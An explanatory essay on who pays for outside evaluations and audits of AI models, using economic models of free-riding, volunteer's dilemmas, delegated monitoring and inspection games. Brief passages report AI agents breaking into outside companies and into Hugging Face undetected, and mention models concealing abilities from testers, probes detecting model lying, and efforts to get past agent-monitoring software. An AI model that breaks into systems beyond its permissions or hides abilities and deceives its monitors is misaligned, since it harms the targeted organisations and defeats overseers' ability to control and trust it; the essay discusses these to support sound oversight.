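# Who pays to check an AI system that many parties rely on

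## Why a check that everyone can use may be bought by no one

Most organisations that rely on an AI model had no part in making it. A developer, also called a lab, trains the model and sells access to it. Other organisations, the deployers, build it into their own products or work. A bank might use it to answer customers, a hospital to summarise notes, and a ministry to sort its mail. Each deployer wants to know whether the model is as safe and as capable as the developer claims, but finding out costs money. Economists asked who should pay for lighthouses and inventions long before anyone asked who should pay to check AI, and much of their answer applies here too. AI adds a complication because the developer decides who can examine the model properly.

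A check is any costly effort to find out whether an AI system is as safe or capable as claimed. The term covers evaluations and audits, which differ considerably in depth. An evaluation is one or more tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it will help to write malware or how often it invents legal citations. An audit is an outside examination of the developer's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria, and it often draws on non-public information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors interview staff and read governance records as well as test the model, since a model can do harm even if its developer never releases it. The proposal has nearly fifty authors, several of them at organisations that do this kind of work and would gain from more of it.

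A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that carries out evaluations or audits. The developer may or may not have paid for the work. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, calls testing under contract to the developer "second-party" and keeps "third-party" for independent work. Most writing on AI policy uses "third-party" for both.

### What each party wants and what each can see

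The developer sees nearly everything, including the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model), the training methods, the internal test results and the incidents. It wants an outside check partly for technical reasons. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry body of leading developers, mentions building confidence in safety claims, independence of method and extra expertise. The developer also has commercial reasons, because an audit can reassure wary corporate customers, help to win government contracts and serve as evidence in court. But it also wants to release on schedule and keep its secrets, so it has views on how large the check should be and where it should stop.

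Third-party evaluators can examine only what the developer lets them. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most had only black-box access, meaning they could send inputs to the model and read its outputs, as any customer can. A few collaborations with government institutes had involved deeper access. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that evaluators need the developer's permission as well as access, and that over 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for a legal safe harbour for independent evaluation. Evaluators also want an income and a reputation for being right, and seeking access and income can damage that reputation.

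A relying party is anyone who acts on the result of a check. A deployer, for instance, sees the model's outputs and whatever the developer publishes, such as the system card, a report that accompanies a new model. It wants to know whether the model will work reliably in its own product, preferably without hiring a team of specialists. It may also want legal protection. Courts have not settled what counts as reasonable care in deploying AI, and a company that relied on a recognised audit can cite it in court if the model later causes harm.

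Insurers want evidence they can use to set a price, and some exclude AI-related harm from their policies because they lack it. Investors want similar evidence. Regulators want to know whether the developer follows the rules, but they can see only what the law or the developer allows, and most governments struggle to hire people who can interpret it. The public bears much of the risk and sees the least. In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) recall that in July 2026 Anthropic reviewed its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. Nobody had detected the break-ins at the time, and the public learned of them because Anthropic chose to disclose them. Freedman and Hadfield use this incident to support a bill to license independent verifiers, but people who doubt the bill may still find the incident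 worrying.

### Costly to produce, cheap to copy

Economists call a good public, whether or not a government supplies it, if one person's use leaves as much for everyone else and nobody can easily keep others from using it. *Public Goods*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Bob, who pays for a streetlight and cannot stop his neighbour Sally from benefiting.

The result of a check has the first property almost by definition, because it is information, and the cost of finding something out does not depend on how many people later learn it. National Academies' *Information Economics* calls this the "first-copy cost", a term from publishing. Nearly all of an audit's cost comes before anyone reads the report, and each additional reader adds only about the cost of an email.

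Keeping others from using a check's findings is possible, but harder than it looks. The economist Arrow (1962) gives the classic account in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. Anyone who buys information can reproduce it for almost nothing and so undercut the seller. Legal protection helps only in part, since using information tends to reveal it. If a large bank commissions a private audit of a model and drops the model a week later, its rivals learn the main finding for free. Arrow also noted that buyers cannot tell what information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. A deployer considering an audit does not know whether the auditors will find a serious flaw or very little.

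Arrow, writing about invention, concluded that a free market will probably put too few resources into producing information. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) reach the same conclusion about checks on AI. They argue that test suites, tools and knowledge of how systems fail help many firms besides the one that pays, so the market supplies too little of them and firms repeat errors that others have already found. This argument is theoretical and does not establish how large the shortfall is.

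No payment scheme removes the conflict between funding an audit and letting everyone use it. Once an audit exists, sharing it with one more reader costs nothing, so the best price is zero, but at that price nobody can earn back the cost of producing it. Any fee high enough to fund the work will turn away some deployers who could have used the result at no extra cost.

### What keeps a check partly private

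Developers have reasons to keep much of what an auditor learns confidential. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) lists information that a model's owner may want to hide from evaluators or the public, beginning with the weights. Under the scheme that Brundage and colleagues propose, boards, executives and in some cases regulators would read the full audit report, and everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version. The full report would then be closer to what economists call a club good, which many people can use at once but others can be kept from using, like a film in a cinema. Whether something is a club good or a public good can change with technology and law. Radio was a public good until digital technology let broadcasters exclude people who didn't pay. For an audit, it depends a good deal on the contract. Requiring publication lets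 everyone benefit but makes it hard to charge anyone, while restricting the report to subscribers lets them fund it but leaves everyone else without it.

Anyone who wants a streetlight badly enough can buy one, but a deployer with money and a good auditor still cannot buy a thorough check of someone else's model unless the developer agrees to it. A shortage of checks therefore does not by itself prove that anyone is free-riding, because willing buyers may lack access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that secure facilities for evaluators would allow much closer scrutiny with limited loss of security, and that the arrangements companies and evaluators have put in place lag well behind what is technically possible.

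Some findings matter to only one deployer. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* quotes two examples from Rumman Chowdhury, who runs a company that builds evaluation infrastructure: an AI agent that decides whether a customer's challenge to an insurance decision is valid, and one that helps drivers navigate. No ready-made test covers either. Because the results would be of little use to a hospital or a law firm, the insurer and the carmaker have a motive to pay for them. Free-riding is mostly a problem for the part of the check that all deployers have in common: whether the underlying model deceives its users, leaks their data or helps an attacker. But the part specific to each deployer depends on this shared part. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on a model can be fully credible only if someone has audited the model itself.

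The results also go out of date, because developers change their models and the software around them all the time. A conclusion that was right when it was reached can mislead within weeks, so the first-copy cost recurs even though copying stays cheap.

### Forty deployers and a $2 million check

Suppose 40 deployers have built the same model into their products, and a thorough check of it costs $2 million. Each deployer would gain $100,000 from having the result, through avoided accidents and saved staff time. These numbers are round to keep the arithmetic simple, and real deployers' gains would differ widely. Regulators, insurers and the public would gain too, but this example leaves them out for now.

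The check costs $2 million and would gain the 40 deployers $4 million in total, so it is worth buying. No deployer will buy it alone, because it would spend $2 million to gain $100,000. If all 40 split the bill, each pays $50,000 and comes out $50,000 ahead. If one declines, the other 39 can cover its share for about $1,300 more each. If they do, and the report is open to all, the one that declined can still read it and comes out $100,000 ahead. Each of the 40 can work out that it would gain more by declining if the others paid.

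Free-riding means benefiting from a check without paying a share of its cost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes two outcomes. Either part of the group pays and the rest free-ride, or everyone holds back, so the good is never produced and nobody gets a free ride. The second outcome is easy to miss, because an audit that nobody commissioned leaves no trace. David Hume saw in the eighteenth century that group size matters. Two neighbours will agree to drain a meadow they share because each knows the project will fail if he backs out, but a thousand will not, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the others. Groups of intermediate size, such as forty, fall somewhere in between, and saying much more about them takes a formal model.

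### Too little, too often, or bent

Complaints that nobody checks AI properly tend to run three problems together. Free-riding, as above, gives too little checking.

Duplication means that several parties pay for the same check. If each of the 40 deployers commissioned its own thorough check of the model, they would spend $80 million to learn what $2 million would have shown. Few would spend $2 million each. More likely, each would spend $50,000 on a shallow test, and together they would spend as much as one thorough check costs without getting one. From outside, the market would look healthy because there would be so much checking. Some repetition is useful, since a second auditor can catch the first one's mistakes, but 40 shallow tests are a poor substitute for a careful second check.

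When there is a conflict of interest, the check is funded and carried out, but the result favours whoever paid. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. They fear something similar in AI, where many evaluators are small and could easily come to depend on developers' money. Some already take it, according to *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a survey of the evaluations that developers cite in their system cards. An auditor can favour a developer without lying, by agreeing to a narrow question or letting the developer choose the timing.

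These problems need separate names because solving one can cause another. If the developer pays for a single check and all 40 deployers can read the report, both the free-riding and the duplication end. Six companies have already promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. But the auditor then depends on the company it examines for its next contract, especially if that company also picks the auditor. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, from the Institute for Law & AI, reports that letting the company pick is the usual arrangement in current American proposals. If a legislature instead forbids the developer to pay and requires every deployer to hire its own auditor, the developer's money no longer influences the auditors, but the deployers are back to 40 separate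 checks, which would cost $80 million if they were thorough.

A check can avoid all of these problems and still be useless if it tests for the wrong thing. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* judges the law's scope too narrow to have changed employers' behavior much.

Someone designing a way to pay for checks can start by predicting which parties will pay without being pushed, because pushing them is wasted effort. The next step is to estimate what the check will cost and find the money that already pays for part of it. The designer can then choose the payer, and decide separately who picks the auditor. If no single payer is suitable, several parties can pool their money in a fund run by a body that none of them controls alone. If too few join, the law may have to compel them.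 Many customers can share the finished audit, but each has to decide how much of it to trust and how much to check again.

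## Predicting when each party will leave the checking to others

If each of the 40 deployers would gain $500,000 from the $2 million check instead of $100,000, the total gain would be $20 million, ten times the price, but still no deployer would buy the check alone. To predict whether anyone will buy a check, it is therefore better to compare the full price with the largest gain to any single party than with the total gain to all parties.

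### When any one party could afford it

Suppose instead that the deployers are a few large banks and that the check is worth $10 million to each. Any of them could buy it and come out $8 million ahead. But a bank that lets another buy it comes out $10 million ahead, so each has a reason to wait. Diekmann (1985) described this situation in *Volunteer's Dilemma* and noted that, unlike in other social traps, no choice is best regardless of what the others do. A bank should buy the check only if it expects that no other bank will.

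The best outcome is that exactly one bank pays, but nothing in the situation picks out which. If the banks are alike, decide at the same time and cannot consult each other, the usual prediction is that each stays out with the same probability, at a level where no bank gains by changing its mind. Write b for the gain to each bank, c for the price, n for the number of banks and s for the chance that a given bank stays out. A bank that pays gets b − c for certain. A bank that stays out gets b unless all n − 1 others stay out too, which happens with probability s^(n−1). The two choices are equally good when

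b − c = b(1 − s^(n−1)), which gives s = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).

Nobody checks only if all n banks stay out, and the chance of that is s^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). With a price of $2 million and a gain of $10 million, the formulas give these results (rounded):

| Banks | Each stays out | Nobody checks | Exactly one checks | Two or more check | Expected number of checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 4% | 32% | 64% | 1.60 |
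| 5 | 67% | 13% | 33% | 53% | 1.66 |
| 20 | 92% | 18% | 32% | 49% | 1.62 |

As the number of banks grows, the chance that nobody checks a model rises toward a ceiling of c/b, here 20%, but the expected number of checks hardly changes. With 20 banks, nearly one model in five goes unchecked, while two or more banks pay to learn the same thing about roughly half of all models. Both problems can arise because the banks decide without coordinating. A regulator who looked only at the average of 1.6 checks per model would miss the unchecked models.

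In this equilibrium, the banks lose the whole saving from sharing a check. Each expects to gain b − c, or $8 million, the same as if it bought its own check and ignored the others. Together, the twenty banks expect to gain $160 million, whereas sharing a single check would give them $198 million.

Letting the banks watch each other would reduce duplication, since no bank would buy a check it could see another had bought, but it would also encourage each bank to wait for another to pay. *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues that gave groups of three people two minutes in which any one of them could pay for all. Somebody paid in about 84% of the groups, but in roughly two-thirds of those, only in the last moments. Deployers might likewise wait for each other until just before a model's release, which would leave too little time for a thorough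 audit.

### Real people volunteer more than the formula predicts

Kopányi-Peuker's experiment tested the formula on 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia, who each made a single decision. If anyone in a group volunteered, everyone in the group received 10 euros, and volunteering cost either 5 or 8 euros. In groups of three with the lower cost, 31% of people volunteered, almost exactly as the formula predicts. In groups of about 100, roughly a fifth volunteered, although the formula predicts less than 1%. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, but only 67% of the groups of three did at the lower cost and 41% at the higher cost.

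Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, also found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as predicted. But larger groups were less likely to end up with no volunteer, contrary to the prediction. They explain this by assuming some random variation in each person's choice. If everyone has a small chance of volunteering against their own interest, a large group will usually contain someone who does.

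So the table's 18% chance of no check may be too high. If each of 20 banks had a one-in-five chance of volunteering, the rate seen in the largest laboratory groups, that figure would fall to about 1%. But the banks would buy four checks on average, at a total cost of $8 million.

It is unclear how far a result about 8 euros carries over to $2 million, but *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) offers some evidence on what happens as the price rises. The study sorted its subjects by motive. "Let-me-do-it" types want to be the one who helps, "last-resort" types help only if nobody else will, and "no-not-me" types would rather leave the deed undone. When helping cost $1 and was anonymous, 22% were let-me-do-it types and 21% were no-not-me types. At $4, the shares were 15% and 40%. Naming the helpers in front of the room raised the share of let-me-do-it types to 36% at $1,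 but only to 19% at $4.

Unlike a student with 8 euros, a company also has to justify its spending to a board. It seems reasonable to expect volunteers for cheap public tests that bring the tester some credit, and to trust the more pessimistic formula more for a full audit.

### How separate efforts add up

The volunteer's dilemma assumes that a party buys either a whole check or none, but some checks can be divided into hours or pieces. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models parties that each choose how much effort to make, pay a fixed cost per unit, and gain a fixed amount if the system works. The chance that it works depends on the sum of their efforts (total effort), the smallest effort (weakest link) or the largest (best shot). These three cases lead to quite different predictions about who pays.

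Adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave, is close to total effort when the testers share what they find, because each extra hour has some chance of exposing a new flaw, whoever pays for it. Suppose a bank would stop buying at 400 hours, because the next hour would be worth less to it than it costs, and a hospital would stop at 300. The bank buys all 400. The hospital buys none, because the total already exceeds the 300 it would have paid for. In general, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost pays for all the testing and the others free-ride, unless their ratios are exactly equal.

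The total always falls short of what would be best for the group, because the bank ignores what an extra hour is worth to the hospital. Adding parties does not help. Twenty hospitals that each want 300 hours still end up with 300 between them, although more hours are now worth buying. A donation raises the total only if it exceeds the 400 hours the bank wanted in the first place. If a foundation donates 100 hours, the bank cuts its own purchase to 300 and the total stays at 400. The bank may also end up paying when the group would be better off if the hospital did, because the hospital can buy testing more cheaply. This happens whenever the bank's gain is large enough to outweigh its higher cost.

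The order of moves also matters. If the bank can credibly announce first that it will pay for nothing, the hospital buys its own 300 hours. The bank gets 100 fewer hours of testing but saves the price of 400, and it may prefer that outcome. If the hospital has to commit first, it pays nothing and the bank buys 400. Varian concludes that whoever wants the most effort should make the party with the lower benefit-cost ratio move first. A fundraiser who starts with the richest deployer may therefore be giving it a chance to refuse.

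Filters against misuse are closer to a weakest link. Suppose ten companies offer the same model, each behind its own filter, and a criminal wants its help to write malware. The criminal can try all ten, so nine well-tested filters do little good if the tenth is poor. No company gains by testing its filter more than the least careful one does, and the level of safety depends on the company with the lowest benefit-cost ratio. Many outcomes are stable, including one where no company tests because no other does.

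Yet if the parties are identical and coordinate on the best of those outcomes, they choose the same effort as a planner acting for all of them would, however many there are. A party that slackens lowers its own safety along with everyone else's, so it cannot free-ride on the others. Problems arise when the parties are unequal. A start-up with little to lose then sets the level of safety for a bank with a great deal to lose, and each newcomer may be weaker still. In that case, the money should go to the weakest party, or the law should set a minimum level of effort. In Varian's analysis, a negligence rule, under which a party pays damages only if its care fell below a set standard, can produce the right effort in this case, while strict liability in general cannot.

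Whether a model can conceal an ability from its testers is a best-shot question, meaning that the most thorough investigation determines the answer, and forty shallow tests that all miss the deception don't help. Only one party needs to pay for that investigation. As with total effort, Varian expects it to be the one with the highest benefit-cost ratio, but if several parties have a strong enough interest, they face the volunteer's dilemma, in which each would rather another paid. The developer can often investigate most cheaply because it already has the access and the staff, but it also has the most to hide.

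Deciding which of these cases an AI check belongs to takes judgment, and most real audits combine more than one. A mistake can still be expensive. A ministry that splits its budget into twenty small grants may do well if the check is a total-effort problem but achieve almost nothing if it is a best-shot problem.

Deployers can also spend money on protecting only themselves. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*, extend Varian's cases to many parties and add this option, which they call self-insurance. Their example is backing up one's own files, whereas a firewall helps to protect the whole network. In their version of total effort with n parties, one party's full contribution provides only 1/n of the full shared protection. Suppose 40 deployers each face an expected loss of $400,000. A full contribution to shared protection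 lowers a deployer's own expected loss by $10,000. A fallback system that covers the whole loss is worth up to $400,000 to that deployer and nothing to the other 39. So a deployer that refuses to help pay for an audit may still care a lot about the risk, and may have spent its money on human reviewers or a contract with a second developer.

### Two checkers and one developer

So far the checkers have collected nothing from the party they check, but a regulator can impose a fine and a large customer can demand a refund. Economists call the parties who want something "principals" and the better-informed party they deal with the "agent". *Monitoring a Common Agent* (Khalil, Martimort and Parigi, 2005) studies two financiers who each fund half of a project. Only the firm that runs the project knows its profit, and the firm wants to keep as much of that profit as it can.

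Each financier chooses a monitoring effort between 0 and 1. Writing p1 and p2 for the two efforts, their joint coverage, meaning the share of the profit that they can verify and recover, is

q = p1 + p2 − p1p2.

The last term subtracts the overlap. If each covers half, together they cover 75%, since some of the second financier's work repeats the first's. The more one does, the less the other adds. Each financier receives a payment t from the firm and half of the recovered profit, and bears the cost of its own monitoring, so with profit θ its payoff is

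t + qθ/2 − C(p).

The amount of monitoring depends on what the financiers can see of each other's work. As a benchmark, Khalil and colleagues imagine that the two merge and act as one. The merged financier sets each effort so that C′(p) = (1 − p)h. The left side is the cost of a little more effort. On the right, h stands for the benefit of discouraging more profitable firms from passing themselves off as this one. (Formally it is (1 − F(θ))/f(θ), where F is the distribution of profits and f its density.)

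Suppose the financiers stay separate and each negotiates its own payment from the firm, but they can verify each other's monitoring or share a common monitor. They then monitor too much, even though each receives only half of what monitoring recovers. Each financier's contract sets a smaller payment when monitoring is heavy, because the firms that accept heavy monitoring are those with low profits. So when one financier increases monitoring, the firm pays less to the other. This shifts part of the cost onto the other financier, and the shift exactly offsets the half of the recovered profit that the first one gives away. Each financier therefore weighs the full benefit of extra monitoring against half its cost, and the condition becomes C′(p) = 2(1 − p)h. All three parties are worse off than under a merger.

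If the financiers cannot verify each other's work, free-riding returns. When one raises its effort by a unit, the other's rises by less than a unit. Call that response ρ. Where there is any monitoring at all, the condition is now

C′(p) = (1 − p)[(1 + ρ)h − (1 − ρ)θ/2].

When ρ equals 1, this condition is the same as the previous one, and monitoring falls as ρ falls. Many equilibria are possible because each financier's effort depends on what it expects the other to do. In every equilibrium, monitoring stops above some level of profit. In some, the two financiers monitor less than a merged financier would at every profit level except the very highest, where monitoring is zero in both cases.

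Suppose, for example, that the cost curve is C(p) = −p − ln(1 − p), which becomes very steep as coverage nears 100%, and that h and θ both equal 1. The merged financier then covers 62% of the profit. Two financiers cover 75% if they can verify each other's work, and between 46% and 75% if they can't, depending on their expectations.

This model fits fairly well when two regulators can each fine the same developer, but not when deployers only want to read the results. Deployers take no money from the developer, so they have no incentive to check too much, only to free-ride. The model's measure of welfare also needs care. The project's profit is fixed in advance, so monitoring only moves money around, and Khalil and colleagues count total welfare as highest when monitoring costs least. A check on an AI model can prevent an accident, so spending less on checks doesn't necessarily raise welfare.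 Whether each checker can see the other's work still matters for AI, and this also bears on two auditors who slacken because of each other.

Having several monitors can be worthwhile. *Multiple-bank lending*, a theoretical paper on firms that borrow from more than one bank, concludes that when the benefit of spreading lenders' risks outweighs free-riding and duplicated effort, several lenders monitor each project more than a single lender would.

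### Hiring one checker for everybody

The classic remedy is to appoint a single monitor. Diamond (1996), in *Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring*, uses it to explain why banks exist. A firm borrows $1 million from 10,000 people who lend $100 each. Monitoring the firm would cost each lender $200, twice what they lent, and $2 million in all, so none of them does it. Instead, they threaten to close the firm if it doesn't pay in full, which sometimes destroys a business that could have paid most of its debt. Monitoring would avoid this waste, a saving worth $200,000, and would cost only $200 if one monitor did it for everyone.

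But the lenders cannot see whether the monitor has done its job. Making the monitor trustworthy has a cost of its own, which Diamond calls the delegation cost. With K for the cost of monitoring once, D for the delegation cost, S for the saving that monitoring brings and m for the number of lenders, delegation pays when

K + D ≤ min[S, m × K].

Hiring a joint auditor and keeping it honest must cost less in total than going without monitoring, and less than having every party do its own. For the 40 deployers with $500,000 each at stake, one audit costs $2 million (K), going without costs $20 million (S) and 40 separate audits cost $80 million (m × K). A joint auditor is therefore worth hiring if keeping it honest costs less than $18 million. If each deployer gains only $100,000, as in the original example, that limit drops to $2 million.

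In Diamond's example, the bank stays honest because it fails if it does not repay its depositors. A bank with a single loan gains nothing from this arrangement, since it fails whenever its borrower does. A bank with two independent loans can be set up to fail only when both go bad, which lowers the probability of failure from 20% to 4%. The total cost of delegation and monitoring is then about $141,000 per loan, below the $200,000 saving. The delegation cost approaches zero as the number of independent loans grows.

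An AI auditor has a harder time than a bank showing that it has done its job, because depositors know at once whether the bank has paid them, while a careless audit can look like a careful one for years. An auditor also can't diversify much, because there are few leading developers and their models may share flaws, so its mistakes could all come to light together. The case for one shared auditor still holds, but the delegation cost may be high, and somebody will have to pay for a way to check the auditor.

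### When the developer responds

Each of these predictions can change once the developer adjusts its behaviour to the checking it expects. Game theorists study this with the inspection game, in which a developer chooses whether to report its model's safety honestly or overstate it, and a regulator chooses whether to inspect. If the regulator always inspected, the developer would be honest and inspection would waste money. But if the regulator never inspected, the developer would overstate, and inspection would become worthwhile again. So each has to vary its choice in a way the other can't predict.

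Rauhut and Junker give the solution in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (2009). The offence rate equals the cost of an inspection divided by the inspector's reward for catching an offence. The inspection rate equals the offender's gain divided by the penalty. Suppose the developer gains $10 million by overstating and the fine is $50 million. An audit costs the regulator $2 million, and catching an offence is worth $10 million to it. The regulator then inspects 20% of the time, and the developer overstates 20% of the time. If the legislature doubles the fine, the regulator inspects only 10% of the time and the developer overstates as often as before. Halving the cost of an audit would halve the offences.

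Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, uses this reasoning to explain why many field studies fail to find that harsher punishment reduces crime. But Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, uses empirical research on criminal justice to rebuild the payoffs and finds that harsher punishment may affect offending.

The laboratory evidence lies in between. Rauhut and Junker had 196 people in Leipzig play 30 rounds as potential thieves or as inspectors. In theory, raising the penalty for a 5-point theft from 6 points to 25 should have cut inspection from 83% to 20% and left theft at 50%. Instead, the heavier penalty deterred thieves, and inspection fell by less than predicted. Rauhut and Junker attribute this to people's limited strategic reasoning. A large developer with lawyers and a regulator with a fixed budget may calculate better than students do, so the warning that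 inspectors will check less when penalties rise deserves some weight.

The same problem can arise when training AI systems. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained one model to solve programming tasks and another to audit its answers, rewarding or penalising each according to the joint outcome. In their equilibrium, the auditing rate equals the solver's incentive to misbehave divided by the gap between its reward and its penalty, so a harsher penalty again means less auditing. To address this, they kept changing the rewards during training, which cut hallucinations by up to 52%.

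A regulator can more simply commit to an inspection rate in advance. If it must audit a random quarter of all releases, the expected fine in the example is $12.5 million, more than the $10 million gain, so the developer has no reason to overstate. The regulator has to keep to this rate even through years when the audits find nothing, which is when a finance ministry will want to cut them.

Free-riding makes the inspection problem worse. If there is no regulator and the 40 deployers have to do the inspecting, none of them will pay for an audit on its own, so the developer can overstate without being caught. A heavier penalty in the contract doesn't change this, because no one is checking for overstatement.

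### When free-riding does no harm

Some economists would consider much of this worry misplaced. Knowledge Problem's *Network Reliability As A Public Good, And What To Do About It*, a blog post about electricity grids, draws on a 1962 article by James Buchanan and Craig Stubblebine. A party invests whenever its own gain from a further improvement exceeds the cost, even if others benefit too. If one user cares enough about reliability, it may pay for more reliability than anyone else wants. The others benefit without paying, but charging them would only shift money between the parties or lead to too much investment.

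The argument is sound given its assumptions, and it fits some cases in AI. Suppose that one of the 40 deployers is a bank that would gain $5 million from the $2 million check, while the other 39 would gain $400,000 each. The bank would buy the check for its own benefit. If it publishes the report and the others want no further checking, there is no shortage of checking to correct, whether or not the arrangement is fair.

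Varian concluded that total effort always falls short, which seems to conflict with the Knowledge Problem blog post. The two make different assumptions about the other users. In Varian's model, everyone still gains a little from each further unit of effort, while in the blog post the smaller users stop gaining before the largest one stops adding effort. Suppose a deeper check would cost another $1 million and would be worth an extra $500,000 to the bank and $100,000 to each of the other 39 users. The bank stops at $2 million, although the group would gain $4.4 million from the extra million. By the blog post's reasoning, the parties would then have every reason to strike a bargain. That is right where bargaining costs little, but it may be expensive for forty organisations that each have their own legal department.

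The bank might also keep the report to itself, or have the auditors test only what matters to banks. If there are two such banks, each can wait for the other.

### Questions to ask of a real case

1. What would each party pay for the result if it knew that nobody else would? Past testing budgets and losses from earlier incidents are better evidence than answers to a survey, because a party that hopes to ride free will understate its interest.
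2. If several parties could justify the whole price, can each see what the others have commissioned? If they can, is there a date by which somebody has to start?
3. Where would the next $100,000 do most good: on more hours of the same testing, on the least careful party, or on the deepest investigation under way?
4. What can each party buy that protects only itself, and has it already done so?
5. Which party can refuse first and be believed?
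6. If two bodies check the same developer, what does each know about how thoroughly the other has worked?
7. What does the developer gain by hiding a problem, and will the checker still want to look after several years of finding nothing?
8. When the keenest payer has bought all it wants, who would still gain from more, and by how much in total?
9. Has anyone with the money asked for access and been refused? If so, collecting more money will not be enough.

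## Costing the check and tracing who pays for it today

The $2 million price of the check has so far been an assumption. Anyone asking forty deployers or a finance ministry for that money will need a proper estimate and will want to know how much of the work is already funded.

### Drawing up the bill

Staff are likely to be the largest cost. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs an expert to match each role on the development team, because it can't audit a role that none of its members understand. Such experts are scarce, and *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that even the premium they are paid may be less than their work is worth to society.

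Outside checks vary widely in how long they take. After AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the only outside investigation took three researchers six days at OpenAI's offices (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*). That is 18 person-days, but the investigators had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. A broader assessment takes far longer. METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, describes one in its *Progress Report* (2026) that covered the internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR used several benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, and one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past the software that monitors its agents.

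The computing bill covers running the model on the tests, which gets expensive when each test is a long task for an agent. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, received $600,000 in July 2026 for its computing budget alone, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*.

Data here means test tasks and their correct answers. Tasks lose their value if they leak, because a developer could train a model on them. SecureBio, which evaluates whether models could help someone make biological weapons, therefore keeps a private set of tasks and regularly compares a model's scores on that set with its scores on the other tasks. Someone has to write the private tasks and replace any that leak.

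The cost of secure access is mostly overhead. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), from the model evaluator Apollo Research, lists physical security, access controls and logging, and mentions progress towards formal certification. Much of this spending is the same for one audit a year as for ten, which favours auditors with many customers.

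An auditor's invoice rarely includes the developer's own staff time. Engineers may have to prepare a version of the model without its safety filters, as SecureBio requests, and lawyers read the draft report for trade secrets. Staff also have to answer the auditor's questions. Chiodo told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

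The $2 million cost of the check might then break down as follows. The figures are invented, but anyone costing a real check can replace each one with their own.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | Six specialists for six months, each costing $350,000 a year | $1,050,000 |
| Computing | Running the model on the tests, at list price | $300,000 |
| Data | 2,000 test items at $150 each | $300,000 |
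| Secure access | A share of the auditor's security and legal costs | $150,000 |
| Developer's time | Two engineers for three months, each costing $400,000 a year | $200,000 |
| Total | | $2,000,000 |

If the developer gives the auditor free use of the model and absorbs its own staff costs, the auditor needs to raise only $1.5 million. Developers often provide free use, but a quarter of the check then depends on the goodwill of the company being examined. If the developer changed its mind, a fund that had raised exactly $1.5 million could not finish the work. It therefore seems wise to price the donated items even when nobody expects to pay for them.

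### How much access, data and computing an audit needs

Auditors and developers argue mostly about access, especially whether an auditor may look inside the model or only read its answers. Goyal and colleagues asked how far more data or more computing could make up for less access. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to stand in for the auditor, and gave each a different mix of access, data and computing. Access ranged from the model's answer alone, through the probabilities behind it, to the hidden layers, where the model does its intermediate calculations. They measured data by the number of queries or transcripts, and computing by the size of the probe.

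In one task, the probe estimated how differently a model treats two groups of people, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a reasonably large probe, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The estimate is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, which anyone can collect from outside.

Catching a dishonest developer required access to more than the model's answers. Goyal and colleagues tested probes against a developer who sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. They scored each probe by the chance that it would rate a random faked response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Probes with access to only the answers scored about 0.5 however many queries they had. On average, adding access to the raw score behind each answer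 raised the result by 0.08, the layer nearest the output by another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input by another 0.05. Using more than about 100 queries per model made little difference.

The remaining task was to detect lying in four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The probes scored 0.90 on average with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. Adding more layers barely improved the score, except on one of the four models.

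Access to one layer was worth more than thirty times as much data for detecting lies, but much less for measuring unequal treatment. The buyer should therefore decide what the audit has to find before negotiating access. A ministry worried about discrimination could accept outside access and ask for more data instead. But if it suspects the developer of faking evidence, no amount of data will make up for seeing only the system's answers.

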